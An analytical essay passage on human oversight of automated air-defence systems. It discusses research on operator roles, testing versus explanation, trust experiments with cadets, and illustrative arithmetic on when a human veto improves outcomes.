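Bode and Watts argue that requiring a person's approval can do harm by making a system seem better controlled than it is. They catalogued automated features in 28 air-defence systems and studied four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that, over decades, militaries gave more tasks to machines and left operators with roles that were minimal but "impossibly complex". An operator does little for most of a shift, then has seconds to judge what the computer has done. Because at least 89 militaries use air-defence systems, this arrangement has come to seem normal without any government openly deciding that it should.

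On this argument, an organisation might keep an approval step that achieves nothing because it satisfies outsiders and gives investigators someone to blame. But the argument rests on four systems with known disasters, which cannot show how often operators prevent one. Bode and Watts want to keep the operator and have international law require the conditions operators need to exercise real control. They warn that training is necessary but not enough on its own. When officials describe a system to a parliament or a court, they should not count an approval step as human control unless it meets those conditions.

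### Would a well-tested machine be better left alone?

Another view is that operators need proof that a system works more than they need an explanation of its decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors have prescribed effective drugs for years without knowing how they worked. Kovite adds that people cannot reliably explain their own decisions, so requiring machines to explain theirs may hold them to a standard that officers do not meet.

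Operators can learn how often a system is right from testing, but not from its explanations. It takes many trials, though, to show that serious errors are rare. To be 95% confident that a system is wrong less than once in 1,000 tracks, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without an error. Those trials must also resemble the battle. If they don't include broken transponders, they can't show whether the system would identify the friendly jet correctly.

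People can also respond to an unfounded claim that a system has been tested. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still in training. The researchers treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But they had randomised whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets reacted sensibly to what they were told, but had no way to find out that it was uninformative.

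A veto can even make a good system worse. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that last-minute human overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and information incomplete. Whether a veto helps depends on how many errors operators catch, how many good recommendations they refuse, and how much harm each mistake does.

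Suppose a machine makes 10,000 recommendations to fire and 200 are wrong. Hurried operators with little information refuse half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. They prevent 100 wrong shots but also block 490 right ones. These refusals do more good than harm only if a wrong shot is more than 4.9 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. That may be true when many airliners are nearby, but not when missiles are falling on a crowded base.

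Suppose the operators now have an independent radar reading and a short, faithful answer to "why not a friendly aircraft?". If they refuse 80% of the wrong recommendations and only 1% of the right ones, they prevent 160 wrong shots and block 98 right ones. The veto is then worthwhile even if a wrong shot does slightly less harm than a wrong refusal. These figures are invented, but they show that whether a human veto is worthwhile depends on what the operator can learn before using it.

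When a weapon has to fire within a few seconds, no display can give the operator enough information to control the decision. People then have to exercise control earlier by deciding which areas the system may cover, which kinds of object it may engage, and when to switch it from automatic mode back to requiring human approval. An officer who makes those decisions has hours to check the flight schedules and ask the engineers what their definition of a missile includes.
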